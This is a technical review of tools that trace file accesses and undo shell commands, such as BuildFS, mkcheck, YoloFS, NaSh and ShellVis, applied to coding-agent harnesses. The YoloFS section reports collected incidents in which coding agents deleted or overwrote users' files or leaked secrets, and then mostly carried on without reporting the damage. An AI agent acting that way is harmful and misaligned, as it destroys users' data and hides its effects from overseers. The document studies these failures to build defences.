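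Riker also compares its model's predictions with the results of the real system calls, and prints a warning if they differ. None of the experiments produced a warning. This check complements the one in fsatrace, because it can catch a call that Riker observed but interpreted wrongly. It can't catch a call that Riker never intercepted, and Curtsinger and Barowy's proof that rebuilds are correct assumes that Riker misses no dependencies this way. A harness that adopted this design would still need an independent check, such as comparing the files before and after each command.

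## BuildFS: matching file accesses to build tasks

ReproZip's process table links each file access to a process, which identifies the responsible command only if every command has its own process. Gradle, a build tool for Java, Kotlin and Android projects, divides a build into *tasks*, such as compiling the code or packing it into an archive. It often runs multiple tasks in one Java process. Suppose one task reads `A.in` and writes `A.out`, and another reads `B.in` and writes `B.out`. The trace shows one process that read two files and wrote two files, so `B.out` appears to depend on `A.in`. Bazel's persistent workers cause the same problem.

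An agent's shell can also run several steps in one process. Some harnesses keep one bash process open for the whole session, so that a `cd` in one step still applies in the next. If the agent runs `echo "debug=1" > dev.conf` in one step and `echo "debug=0" > prod.conf` in another, bash writes both files itself, so the process table would list the same process for both.

*A Model for Detecting Faults in Build Specifications* (Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2020) describes BuildFS, a tool that matches file accesses to build tasks by marking in the trace where each task begins and ends. BuildFS then checks each task's file accesses against its declared inputs and outputs.

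### Markers in the trace

BuildFS runs the build under strace. Before each task, added code prints the task's declarations and a line such as `#BuildFS#: Begin config`, and after the task it prints a matching `End` line. Printing makes a `write` system call, so strace logs these lines in sequence with the task's file accesses. BuildFS then assigns the file accesses between the `Begin` and `End` lines to that task.

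For Gradle, the added code is a 90-line plugin, which a user loads with four lines in the build script. For Make, it is an eight-line script that Make runs in place of its usual shell, and the Makefile doesn't change. In both cases BuildFS gets the declarations from the build tool during the build, so it doesn't have to parse build scripts, and its list includes files whose names a script computes.

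### Two tasks in one process

Suppose a Gradle build in the directory `/p` has a task called `config`, which writes a header, and a task called `docs`, which converts a guide to HTML. A simplified trace would look like this:

```
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: config input /p/settings.json")
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: config output /p/src/config.h")
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: Begin config")
700 openat(AT_FDCWD, "settings.json", O_RDONLY) = 5
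700 openat(AT_FDCWD, "src", O_RDONLY|O_DIRECTORY) = 6
700 openat(6, "config.h", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT) = 7
700 close(7)   close(6)   close(5)
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: End config")
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: docs input /p/docs/guide.md")
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: docs output /p/docs/guide.html")
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: Begin docs")
700 openat(AT_FDCWD, "src/config.h", O_RDONLY) = 5
700 clone() = 701
701 chdir("docs") = 0
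701 openat(AT_FDCWD, "guide.md", O_RDONLY) = 6
701 openat(AT_FDCWD, "guide.html", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT) = 7
700 write(1, "#BuildFS#: End docs")
```

BuildFS translates these calls into a small language with operations for reading a file (`consume`), writing one (`produce`), setting or deleting a descriptor, and starting a process. For each process it keeps a table of the path behind every descriptor. It stores the working directory in the same table, under the name `fd0`:

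| Call | Operations in the model | Full path |
|---|---|---|
| 700 opens `settings.json` | `fd5 = "settings.json" at fd0`, `consume(fd5)` | `/p/settings.json` |
| 700 opens the directory `src` | `fd6 = "src" at fd0` | `/p/src` |
| 700 creates `config.h` relative to descriptor 6 | `fd7 = "config.h" at fd6`, `produce(fd7)` | `/p/src/config.h` |
| 700 closes all three | `del(fd7)`, `del(fd6)`, `del(fd5)` | |
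| 700 opens `src/config.h` | `fd5 = "src/config.h" at fd0`, `consume(fd5)` | `/p/src/config.h` |
| 700 starts 701 | `newproc 701 from 700` | |
| 701 changes directory | `fd0 = "docs" at fd0` | `/p/docs` |
| 701 opens `guide.md` | `fd6 = "guide.md" at fd0`, `consume(fd6)` | `/p/docs/guide.md` |
| 701 creates `guide.html` | `fd7 = "guide.html" at fd0`, `produce(fd7)` | `/p/docs/guide.html` |

The new process starts with a copy of its parent's table, so a `chdir` in the new process doesn't affect process 700. BuildFS also resolves `config.h` relative to descriptor 6, whereas fabricate would ignore the descriptor.

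BuildFS now finds two faults in `docs`. The task has a *missing input*, because it read `config.h` without declaring it. If the user edits `settings.json`, Gradle will regenerate the header but skip `docs`, leaving the guide out of date. There is also an *ordering violation*, because one task writes `config.h` and the other reads it, but the build doesn't specify which must run first. Without the markers, the trace would only show process 700 reading back a file it had just written. BuildFS can also report a *missing output*, a file that a task wrote but didn't declare.

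A declared directory covers every file in it. BuildFS also accepts an undeclared read if the file is an input of an earlier task whose output the current task declares as an input. For example, if `docs` declared `config.h`, it could also read `settings.json` and BuildFS would not report it. This rule can hide a fault, because Gradle decides what to rerun by comparing file contents. If an edit to `settings.json` left `config.h` identical, Gradle would skip `docs`, even though `docs` reads the edited setting directly.

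### Marking an agent's steps

A harness could put similar markers around each command it sends to a persistent shell. It should write them somewhere other than standard output, or they will end up in the model's input. A random identifier in each marker would also help, because otherwise a command that prints an old log could look like the start of a new step.

Markers would match the two `echo` commands to their steps, but they would assign a background server's writes to whichever step was running at the time, as ReproZip's sorting by time does. The harness could instead assign each process's writes to the step in which the process started, but this fails for Gradle, which by default keeps its Java process running between builds. If the agent runs Gradle in steps 4 and 6, the process that started in step 4 may also run the build in step 6. Neither rule is right in both cases, so the harness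 could apply both and label a change as uncertain when they disagree.

Tasks that run at the same time in one process need even finer tracking. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that BuildFS can separate them by following the thread that runs each task and any threads it starts. But they didn't test this, because they ran every build in their study sequentially. The method might fail if a task's work runs on an existing thread.

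Recorders built for agents have similar trouble. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier tool, AgentSight, links system activity to the model's requests by process ancestry, timing and matching arguments. Agent-Warden marks the processes and files that an agent's work has influenced, but all the threads of a process share one marker. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each model interaction a label that passes to child processes and files. This helps with delayed work, but the paper doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong.

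### Testing a build by changing its files

Licker and Rice, in *Detecting Incorrect Build Rules*, had already used traces to find faults in builds. Their tool, mkcheck, doesn't look at the declarations. It tests what the build tool does when a file changes:

1. It runs a full build under ptrace and draws a graph that connects everything a process read to everything it wrote.
2. It changes one source file, usually by updating its timestamp, and runs the build again.
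3. It compares the outputs that changed with those that the graph says should have changed.
4. It repeats the last two steps for every source file it tests.

Suppose `main.c` includes `config.h`, but the Makefile doesn't mention the header. The graph connects `config.h` to `main.o`. When mkcheck changes the header, Make doesn't rebuild `main.o`, so mkcheck reports a missing dependency. If Make rebuilt a file that the graph doesn't connect to the header, mkcheck would report an unnecessary rebuild.

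Licker and Rice searched GitHub for about 500 projects with handwritten Makefiles or custom build rules, and tested those that compiled with little or no change. They found problems in 30 projects, including the Linux kernel, MySQL Server and Redis. In Redis, 87 of the 545 files they tested triggered an incorrect rebuild. Every non-trivial project with a handwritten Makefile had at least one problem. A common mistake was to list a Python script that generates code as a dependency but leave out the modules it imports.

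The BuildFS researchers fixed the rules in 10 projects and tested them again. Where they couldn't fix a fault, they put an error into the file missing from the rule and ran the build, which still succeeded because it recompiled nothing. These checks are convincing evidence that the faults were real.

mkcheck can't check Gradle or other Java builds, because its graph would connect every input of the Java process to every output. The same merging caused false alarms in three of the other projects, where the build tool's own process copied many files.

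### What BuildFS found

Sotiropoulos and colleagues ran BuildFS on 612 popular projects. They had selected 600 Gradle projects, but only 312 built without manual setup.

| | Gradle, 312 projects | Make, 300 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with a fault | 73 | 251 |
| Missing inputs | 122, in 58 projects | 15,740 rules, in 249 projects |
| Missing outputs | 35, in 21 projects | not applicable |
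| Ordering violations | 80, in 25 projects | 14, in 5 projects |

The count of 15,740 is higher than the number of separate mistakes. Developers often put a list of headers in one variable and use that variable in many rules, so one header missing from the list can be counted many times.

Some faults had visible effects. The `caffeine` project could upload an empty archive of its source code if two tasks ran in the wrong order. In `junit-reporter`, a task that wrote an undeclared file ran again on every build, and fixing this made builds eight times faster. Sotiropoulos and colleagues sent fixes to 71 projects, and the developers of 47 fixed a total of 237 issues. (The paper's abstract gives 247, but its table adds up to 237.)

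On the 300 Make projects, BuildFS was much faster than mkcheck:

| Total time per project | BuildFS | mkcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.7 s | 187 s |
| Average | 22 s | 3,390 s |

In a project-by-project comparison, BuildFS was 39 times faster than mkcheck at the median and 74 times faster on average. The difference comes from the number of builds, since tracing roughly doubles build time with both tools. BuildFS needs only one build, while mkcheck needs another for every file it tests, which took 3.3 days for the program Ghostscript.

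Tests of a third tool, VeriBuild, give similar evidence. In *Escaping Dependency Hell* (2020), Fan, Wang and colleagues ran it on 42 well-maintained projects and judged 2,217 of its 2,498 reports correct. Developers had confirmed 398 of the 703 reports the team submitted.

Declarations are therefore often incomplete, even when developers maintain them for years. But most of this evidence concerns files that commands read, while undoing a command depends mainly on which files it wrote. BuildFS couldn't report undeclared writes in Make projects because it assumes every Make rule may write any file. The evidence on writes comes mostly from the 35 missing outputs in Gradle projects.

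### Accesses that the traces miss

Neither study measured how many file accesses its traces missed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues reproduced the faults that BuildFS reported, and Licker and Rice confirmed those their own tool reported, but these checks only test whether the reported faults were real. Licker and Rice say their projects contained too many files to check by hand for missed faults. If strace or ptrace misses an access that the build rule also omits, neither tool can detect the fault.

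mkcheck can expose some gaps by accident. If the trace misses a read that the rule does declare, the output changes when the graph says it shouldn't, and mkcheck reports an unnecessary rebuild. Somebody who investigated the report could then find the missing access.

Even a complete trace, like a CDE package, covers only what happened in one run. For example, if a Makefile uses an undeclared file only when the computer's language is set to US English, BuildFS would miss that file when tracing a build under another language setting. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) compares the packages that agent-written software declares with those it loads. This comparison has the same limitation, and the paper assumes such cases are rare.

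Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* that no earlier study had listed the real faults to measure tools against. They made such a list for 12 projects, each at 20 successive versions, and used it to compare BuildFS with their own tool. BuildFS reported 1,600 missing dependencies, of which 187 were false, and missed 206 real ones. By these counts, it found about 87% of the real faults, although the paper gives 81.5%. BuildFS also failed to analyse Redis and OpenCV.

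Sotiropoulos and colleagues had argued that BuildFS can't produce false reports of this kind. Most of the false reports came from one project, where BuildFS attached faults to a target called `all`, which stands for a group of files rather than a single file. The mistake was in interpreting the trace, not in recording it. Some of the errors may come from how Lyu and colleagues ran BuildFS, since they describe it as building each target separately, while its developers describe a single full build.

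The BuildFS list of real faults doesn't show how complete the traces are, because it also came from tracing builds. A better test would run programs whose file accesses are known in advance and count how many appear in the trace.

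## YoloFS and other systems that record an agent's file changes

YoloFS, a Linux filesystem for coding agents, records the changes that shell commands make to files and keeps the old versions. Claude Code's checkpoints miss these changes, and the tracers in build tools rarely save a file's old version before a command changes it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong and colleagues, describes YoloFS and studies how agents have damaged users' files.

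### 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

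Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrating any harm. Zhong and colleagues classified the effects of the 207 incidents and attacks. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop the categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

Of the reports detailed enough to classify, 42% involved harm outside the project directory: 15% affected system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets such as passwords. One agent removed the entire toolchain while trying to fix a missing header file. A shadow repository that covers only the project would have no copy of those files, and tup by default would not record their deletion.

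Overwritten files accounted for 44% of the classified cases, deleted files for 39%, and leaks of secrets, which an undo feature can't reverse, for 17%. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a harness can't rely on the model to report the damage. Users could not fully recover their files in 40% of cases, while 31% of cases were easy to repair, for instance with `git checkout`.

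These percentages don't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. People probably report a lost home directory more often than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so permanent losses and harm outside the project may make up a smaller share of all accidents than of reported ones. Still, the reports are good evidence that such accidents happen, and that a recorder limited to the project would miss some of the worst ones.

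### How YoloFS records a command

YoloFS is a layer in the kernel on top of the computer's existing filesystem. Its command-line program, `yolo`, runs each agent command in a namespace where YoloFS is the root directory, so absolute paths also go through it. Like tup's FUSE filesystem, YoloFS receives every file request from the command, but it doesn't apply the changes to the real files. It stages them in three structures:

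- The *flat file store* holds the contents of new and changed files, each under a number.
- The *override tree* maps each changed path to a numbered file in the store, to a real file at some other path, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
- The *session journal* is a file on disk to which YoloFS adds a line whenever the override tree changes.

Suppose a project contains a 2 GB file called `results.csv`. The agent runs `mv results.csv old.csv` and then `python3 run.py`, which writes a new `results.csv` and deletes `notes.txt`. A simplified journal would look like this:

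```
R  results.csv  old.csv     before: real results.csv, nothing
P  step-1
S  results.csv  file 1      before: nothing
D  notes.txt                before: real notes.txt
P  step-2
```

`R` stands for a rename, `S` for a staged file and `D` for a deletion. `P` marks a snapshot, which `yolo` takes after each command by default. A snapshot only adds this marker to the journal and increases a counter, without copying any files.

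The rename copies nothing either, because the override tree can record that `old.csv` now refers to the real `results.csv`. For the same rename, OverlayFS, Linux's built-in overlay filesystem, would copy all 2 GB into its upper layer.

The "before" fields point to the pre-images, which in this example are real files that YoloFS has left untouched. If a third command adds a line to the new `results.csv`, the counter shows that there has been a snapshot since YoloFS created file 1, so YoloFS keeps file 1 and puts the changed version in file 2. The old contents also survive when a program truncates a file as it opens it, because YoloFS creates an empty file in the store and leaves the old contents where they were.

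After each command, `yolo` reads the journal lines written since the previous marker and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. It doesn't have to scan the project or replay the whole session, because each line records what was at the path before.

At the end of a session, the user runs `yolo review` to list the net changes, then `yolo commit` to apply them to the real files or `yolo abort` to discard them. The agent can't commit or abort. The user can also leave the changes staged and decide later. The journal and the staged files are on disk, so they survive a crash, whereas ReproZip would lose its trace of the unfinished run.

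### Returning to a snapshot

The agent can undo its own mistakes before the user reviews anything. If it *travels* back to `step-1`, `yolo` rebuilds the override tree from the journal and gives it to the kernel. The new `results.csv` disappears and `notes.txt` returns.

The journal keeps the lines for the abandoned step and adds one for the travel, so the agent can return to `step-2` if going back was a mistake. The user can also see what the agent tried and abandoned. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues point out that a rollback in ZFS, a filesystem with built-in snapshots, discards everything after the restored snapshot.

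But travel restores a complete earlier state, so the agent can't use it to undo `step-1` and keep `step-2`. The journal also wouldn't help much in deciding whether undoing only `step-1` was safe, because it doesn't record ordinary reads. It records an access that changes nothing only if YoloFS asked the user about it or blocked it. If `run.py` had read `old.csv`, the journal wouldn't connect the two steps.

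Attribution in YoloFS has the same weakness as BuildFS's markers. The journal lines don't identify a process, so YoloFS would apparently list a background server's writes under whichever step was running at the time.

Committing the agent's changes could also overwrite the user's own edits. The user may fix a typo in the real `main.c` while the agent's version is staged. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the commit procedure replaces the real file with the staged version without checking whether the real file has changed since staging. A harness could save a hash of the real file when it stages the new version, and warn the user if the hash no longer matches.

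### Tasks with hidden side effects

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would use this record to correct itself. They created 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a code formatter, also did damage. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it no extra instructions to look for destructive changes.

| What hid the damage | Tasks | Agent undid it |
|---|---|---|
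| One readable script | 3 | 2 |
| A Makefile that calls a script | 3 | 2 |
| A longer chain of scripts | 2 | 2 |
| A compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 |

In one of the tasks with a compiled program, a lint command, which should only check code for mistakes, deleted two source files. The agent saw the deletions in the list of changes, reasoned that they were unusual for a lint tool, and returned to the previous snapshot. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it.

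In one of the three failures, the `deploy` task, a script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In the other two, it accepted overwritten settings as a normal result of installing or fixing something. How well the damage was hidden had little to do with these failures. All three changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether users would.

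The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot. It would be harder to find among the hundreds of files that `npm install` adds. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues ran YoloFS with a different model on 102 similar tasks, and the agent reverted changes in 66 of them. Their own recorder combines strace with a comparison of the workspace before and after each command.

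### Routine tasks

To test whether staging broke ordinary work, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 simple tasks, each with one operation, such as copying a file or searching a directory. The tasks used paths inside the project, outside it, or behind a symbolic link.

YoloFS asks the user before a command accesses certain files, because an undo can't make the agent forget a secret it has read. The user can answer once or set a rule for that path. Zhong and colleagues counted how often an agent had to wait for an answer:

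| | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the number of permission questions in Claude Code without reducing its success rate, but Codex asked just as few. An automated test program answered the questions and always allowed access, so the results don't measure how well people would decide. The count also leaves out the final review because it happens after the agent finishes. For a long session with many changed files, that review could take longer than answering the questions.

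### What staging costs

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with OverlayFS and with BranchFS, a research filesystem for agents that uses FUSE. This table shows how much each one changed the speed of reading and writing a 1 GB staged file, relative to the ordinary Linux filesystem ext4:

| | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from memory | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | −2% | −15% | −85% |
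| Random read from memory | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | −1% | −12% | −84% |

YoloFS avoids the extra trips between the kernel and a FUSE program that slowed tup. But when a program first opens a real file for writing without truncating it, YoloFS has to copy the whole file. The test file was already in the staging area, so these figures don't include that copy. For a command that changes one line in a large database file, copying could take most of the time.

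A more realistic test made a series of changes to the Linux kernel. For each change, it searched and read files, edited them, rebuilt the kernel and made a git commit. YoloFS took about as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

YoloFS and OverlayFS differed most clearly in how they handled snapshots. OverlayFS needs another layer for each snapshot, and a file lookup may have to search every layer. In the test, it couldn't go beyond about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the kernel to accept. YoloFS looks up files only in the current override tree, so it didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated.

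These results suggest that a kernel filesystem is the fastest way to stage an agent's changes, but it is harder to install. YoloFS supports two Linux versions, 6.8 and 7.0, and many users can't add kernel code to the machine or container where their agent runs.

### NaSh and the inverse overlay

One drawback of staging is that the user's editor, which runs outside the staged view, doesn't show the agent's work until the user commits. Committing gives up the ability to undo. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) identify this problem in *NaSh* and propose a way around it. NaSh is a proposed shell in which the user types a request in ordinary language and a language model writes the commands. The paper reports no measurements, whereas Zhong and colleagues built and tested YoloFS.

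Gyawali and colleagues first consider giving each command its own overlay. If a command was only meant to search for something, the shell could discard its overlay, along with any temporary files. For other commands, the shell would keep the overlay until the user decides what to do with it. The researchers object that the layers pile up, as OverlayFS's did in the YoloFS tests, and that changes to special files, such as kernel settings in `/proc`, have no effect inside an overlay.

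Their alternative is an *inverse overlay*, which changes the real files at once and puts the old versions in a layer:

| | Overlay | Inverse overlay |
|---|---|---|
| New version | in the layer | in the real file |
| Old version | in the real file | in the layer |
| When other programs see the change | after the commit | immediately |
| To commit | copy the layer to the real files | delete the layer |
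| To undo | delete the layer | copy the old versions back |

Each command would have its own layer of pre-images. File lookups wouldn't have to search these layers, so a long history would take up disk space but wouldn't slow lookups. The shell could delete the oldest layers when the disk fills up. It could also use each command's layer to list what the command changed, including metadata.

An inverse overlay gives less protection than an overlay while the command runs. If an agent overwrites the settings of a running web server, the server may load the bad settings before anyone can undo the change. An inverse overlay would also copy more in some cases. When a program truncates a file, an overlay only has to create an empty one, but an inverse overlay must first save the whole old file. Gyawali and colleagues don't explain how they would save it. Reflinks, which rr uses, would make this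 take little time and disk space on filesystems that support them.

In exchange, the user could undo one command and keep the later ones, or restore only some of the files that command had changed. The shell would detect conflicts by giving each file an identifier and a version number. If a later command had changed the same file, the version numbers wouldn't match and the shell would ask the user what to do.

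Some conflicts can't be detected from version numbers. For example, if one command installs a package and the next installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first command breaks the second package, even if the two commands changed none of the same files. Gyawali and colleagues say that detecting this would require extensive tracing, such as recording all file reads, and hints from the applications. The build tools in the earlier sections already trace reads, so this part of the problem is less open than their paper suggests.

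### ShellVis

ShellVis also uses overlays, but for people who write shell scripts rather than for agents. Each time it reruns a script, it shows each command's output and file changes next to the line that caused them.

*ShellVis* gives an example of why it isn't enough to record only a script's overall changes. A user wants to sort photos into folders by year and writes a loop containing `mv $f $year`. No folder called `2022` exists yet, so `mv` renames the first photo from that year to `2022`. A later pass through the loop replaces it with another photo. Comparing the files before and after the script would show one file called `2022` and several missing photos, but not that one photo had overwritten another. ShellVis shows the file changes for each pass.

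To separate each command's changes, ShellVis stacks two union filesystems, which work like overlays. Each command writes to the upper one. When the command ends, ShellVis lists the changes, merges them into the lower filesystem and empties the upper one for the next command. The lower filesystem therefore contains the combined result of the script so far, and the number of layers doesn't grow. Merging replaces earlier versions of files, so ShellVis can't go back to the state between two commands, but it doesn't need to because it can run the script again.

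ShellVis also rewrites the script so that it reports when each command starts and ends, much as BuildFS adds markers to a trace. The reports include changes to shell variables and the working directory, which a harness could use to explain why a later command wrote to an unexpected place.

If two commands write at the same time, ShellVis may assign a change to the wrong command. The current macOS prototype also has a gap like the one in tup's degraded mode, because an absolute path leads to the real file instead of the sandbox. ShellVis's developers, Horowitz and Heer, therefore say it isn't ready for users who may not know about the problem.

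ShellVis has been built and tested, though on a much smaller scale than YoloFS. The photo script took about 3.5 seconds under ShellVis and 0.5 seconds without it. Most of the extra time seems to come from sending reports between the script and the ShellVis server, not from the filesystem. All seven programmers in a study gave the line-by-line feedback and the sandbox the highest rating for helpfulness. This shows that people like to see a command's file changes, but not that the list is complete.

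### Ideas credited to build tools

YoloFS resembles tup, which serves a filesystem to each command, and Bazel, which gives each command a private place to write. But Zhong and colleagues don't cite tup, Bazel, fabricate, CDE or ReproZip. They compare YoloFS with version control, filesystems that keep old versions, union filesystems and systems that group file operations into transactions. They mention ClearCase, but only as a version control system. The similarity to build tools may therefore be a coincidence.

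Gyawali and colleagues credit AutoBash, which tracks cause and effect while a user repairs a computer's configuration, and Speculator, which uses checkpoints to reverse work done too early. They also discuss earlier sandboxes for shell commands, including MBOX and try, a Linux tool that runs a command in an overlay and then asks the user whether to keep the changes. ShellVis takes its sandbox design directly from try. The only link to build tools in *ShellVis* is a footnote that suggests using fsatrace, Rattle's tracer, to assign simultaneous writes to the right command.

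*TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that speeds up agents by running some of their commands early and out of order. To check whether an early result is still valid, the system runs the shell commands under the build tool Riker and converts Riker's statements into a read set, a write set, an *absence set* and a set of other effects. The absence set contains negative dependencies, such as the failed search for `settings.local.json` in `make config`.

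For each file a command read, TomasuLLM also stores a hash of its contents and permissions. For directories it stores their state, and for missing files it records that they were missing. It checks all of these again before it accepts an early result. If the agent edited `main.c` after an early test run had read it, the check would fail. TomasuLLM reuses the results of commands such as tests and compilations only if it can also show that the record is complete.

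Like ReproZip, TomasuLLM covers only the command and the processes it starts, so it would miss work done by a server that was already running. It uses its record to decide whether a result still holds, which doesn't require old file contents. An undo feature could use the same record to find the later steps that an undo would affect, which YoloFS's journal can't do. To restore the files, the feature would still need YoloFS's staged versions or NaSh's saved ones.

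## One command worked through: from an access record to an undo

Suppose an agent runs this script, `change.sh`, in a user's project on Linux:

```
#!/bin/sh
sed -i 's/port=8080/port=9090/' config.ini
rm build/old.o
mv notes.txt docs/
(sleep 60; echo finished > late.log) &
```

The script changes a port number, deletes an old object file and moves the user's notes to `docs/notes.txt`. Its last line starts a background process that waits a minute and then writes `late.log`. The shell doesn't wait for that process, so the script ends almost immediately. Neither `docs/notes.txt` nor `late.log` exists before the script runs.

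### The file operations in order

```
1  sed     opens config.ini for reading
2  sed     creates sedA1b2C3 and writes the new text to it
3  sed     renames sedA1b2C3 to config.ini
4  rm      deletes build/old.o
5  mv      renames notes.txt to docs/notes.txt
           (the script exits)
6  shell   creates late.log and writes to it, 60 seconds later
```

GNU sed never writes to the original file, even though `-i` stands for "in place". According to GNU's *Command-Line Options*, sed sends its output to a temporary file and then renames that file to the original name. It keeps no backup unless the user adds a suffix, as in `-i.bak`. *in place editing of files* (2011) notes that strace confirms this. The temporary file is in the same directory as `config.ini`. In *sed*, nokangaroo (2020) proposed giving it a hidden name because it showed up in file managers.

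The rename replaces `config.ini` atomically, according to the Linux manual page *rename(2)*, so no other program can find the name missing. A recorder that looked only for writes to `config.ini` would find none. As the 2011 post described it, Perl's `-i` option made the same edit by opening the original, deleting it and creating a new file with the same name, so a recorder would have to recognise that sequence too.

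Since a patch by Eggert (2018), `mv` first tries the system call `renameat2` with the flag `RENAME_NOREPLACE`, which makes the call fail if the destination already exists. The glibc mailing list's *Add renameat2 function* (2018) confirms that `mv` is meant to behave this way wherever the kernel supports it. If `docs` were on a different filesystem, `mv` would copy the file and then remove the original, as GNU's *mv* explains. Operation 5 would then be a read, a write and a deletion.

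### What each tool would hold

The table assumes that fabricate 1.29.3 uses strace and that CDE is packing. It also assumes that tup and Bazel run the script from a rule that doesn't declare these changes as outputs, and that Bazel uses its Linux sandbox. YoloFS is the staging filesystem. Every cell is inferred from documented behaviour or source code and hasn't been tested.

| Operation | fabricate | tup | Bazel | CDE | ReproZip | YoloFS |
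|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. read `config.ini` | nothing separate | request, not saved | nothing | old text | a read, with process and time | nothing |
| 2. create `sedA1b2C3` | nothing | request, not saved | nothing | a link or an empty copy | a write, with process and time | a new file |
| 3. rename it to `config.ini` | hash of the new text | request, not saved | nothing; real file unchanged | new text or an empty file | at most a write to `config.ini` | both names and the old file |
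| 4. delete `build/old.o` | nothing | request, not saved | nothing; real file unchanged | nothing | nothing | the deletion and the old file |
| 5. move `notes.txt` | nothing | request, not saved | nothing; real file unchanged | probably nothing useful | at most a write to the new name | both names |
| 6. write `late.log` | hash of the log, if strace waits | uncertain | nothing; Bazel kills the process | the log or an empty file, if still tracing | a write, with process and time, if still tracing | a new file, under a later step |

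tup saves none of the requests because it treats an undeclared write as an error. It may also refuse some of the operations, since it doesn't expect a command to change source files.

CDE briefly holds the old version of `config.ini`, which an undo could use. When sed reads the file, `cde` links or copies it into the package. Even a hard link would preserve the old text, because sed never writes to the original file. But `cde` then repeats operation 3 inside the package, which replaces the old version.

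fabricate misses the move because it traces `rename` but not `renameat2`. With a version of `mv` from before Eggert's patch, it would have listed `docs/notes.txt` as an output.

strace normally follows background processes until they end, so fabricate would probably wait the full minute for `late.log`. This creates another problem, because the code of fabricate takes the script's exit status from the last process to exit. If the late write failed because the disk was full, fabricate would treat the whole script as failed and save nothing, not even the change to `config.ini`.

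The most complete record of changes is YoloFS's journal, which would look roughly like this:

```
S  sedA1b2C3    file 1            before: nothing
R  sedA1b2C3    config.ini        before: file 1, real config.ini
D  build/old.o                    before: real build/old.o
R  notes.txt    docs/notes.txt    before: real notes.txt, nothing
P  step-1
S  late.log     file 2            before: nothing
```

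### Attempting the undo from each record

A correct undo would restore the old `config.ini` and `build/old.o`, move the notes back and delete `late.log`.

fabricate's `autoclean` would delete `late.log`, which is right, but also `config.ini`, leaving the project with no settings file at all. Running the script again wouldn't help, because sed needs an existing `config.ini` to edit.

The access-time method in fabricate 1.13 would do more damage. Judging by the copy in Debian, it would list `docs/notes.txt` as an output, and `autoclean` would then delete the only copy of the user's notes. The method also stops observing when the script exits, so it would miss `late.log`.

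With tup, a harness would have no saved record to work from. If it had kept the requests, it could move the notes back, because that takes only their old and new names. It still couldn't restore the other two files without their contents.

Bazel leaves nothing to undo because the real files never changed. The user doesn't get the new port number either.

Restoring `config.ini` from CDE's package would either leave the port at 9090 or replace the settings with an empty file. ReproZip's database could probably show that sed changed `config.ini`, but it wouldn't contain the old text. It also couldn't show whether deleting `late.log` was safe, because its records look the same for a new log and an overwritten one.

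Until the user commits the changes, YoloFS can undo everything in this script by aborting the session or returning to an earlier snapshot. The background process must finish first, or `late.log` could still appear after the undo.

### Contents, order and metadata

A harness that lets commands change the real files has to save the information needed for an undo itself. For `config.ini` and `build/old.o`, it needs copies made before the command changes them. For the notes, the old and new names are enough if the move didn't overwrite anything. A log of the flags and return values from `mv` can show this, because a `renameat2` call with `RENAME_NOREPLACE` succeeds only if nothing exists at the destination.

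The harness also needs the order of the operations. Suppose it tries to reverse sed's changes from the beginning:

1. To reverse operation 2, it tries to delete `sedA1b2C3`, but that name no longer exists.
2. To reverse operation 3, it renames `config.ini` back to `sedA1b2C3` and restores the old `config.ini`.

The settings are correct again, but the project now contains a stray temporary file. Reversing operation 3 first would avoid this, because the harness would then find `sedA1b2C3` and delete it.

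Another method is to ignore the intermediate steps and restore each path to its original state. YoloFS's journal supports this because the first "before" entry for a path records what was there at the start of a step. Order still matters because if the script ran sed twice on `config.ini`, the harness would have two pre-images, and only the earlier one would contain the user's original text.

Restoring a file may take more than writing its old text back. In a bug report to GNU (2021), a user complained that `sed -i` had changed a read-only file. The reply was that sed replaces the file instead of writing to it, so the original's permissions don't prevent the change. An undo that tried to write the old text into a read-only `config.ini` would normally fail, so the undo would have to rename a saved copy into place, as sed does.

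Writing the old text into the new file would not undo sed's effect on links. If `config.ini` has another hard-linked name, that name still leads to the old file after sed runs, so the two names no longer refer to the same file. If `config.ini` is a symbolic link, sed by default replaces it with an ordinary file and leaves the link's target unchanged.

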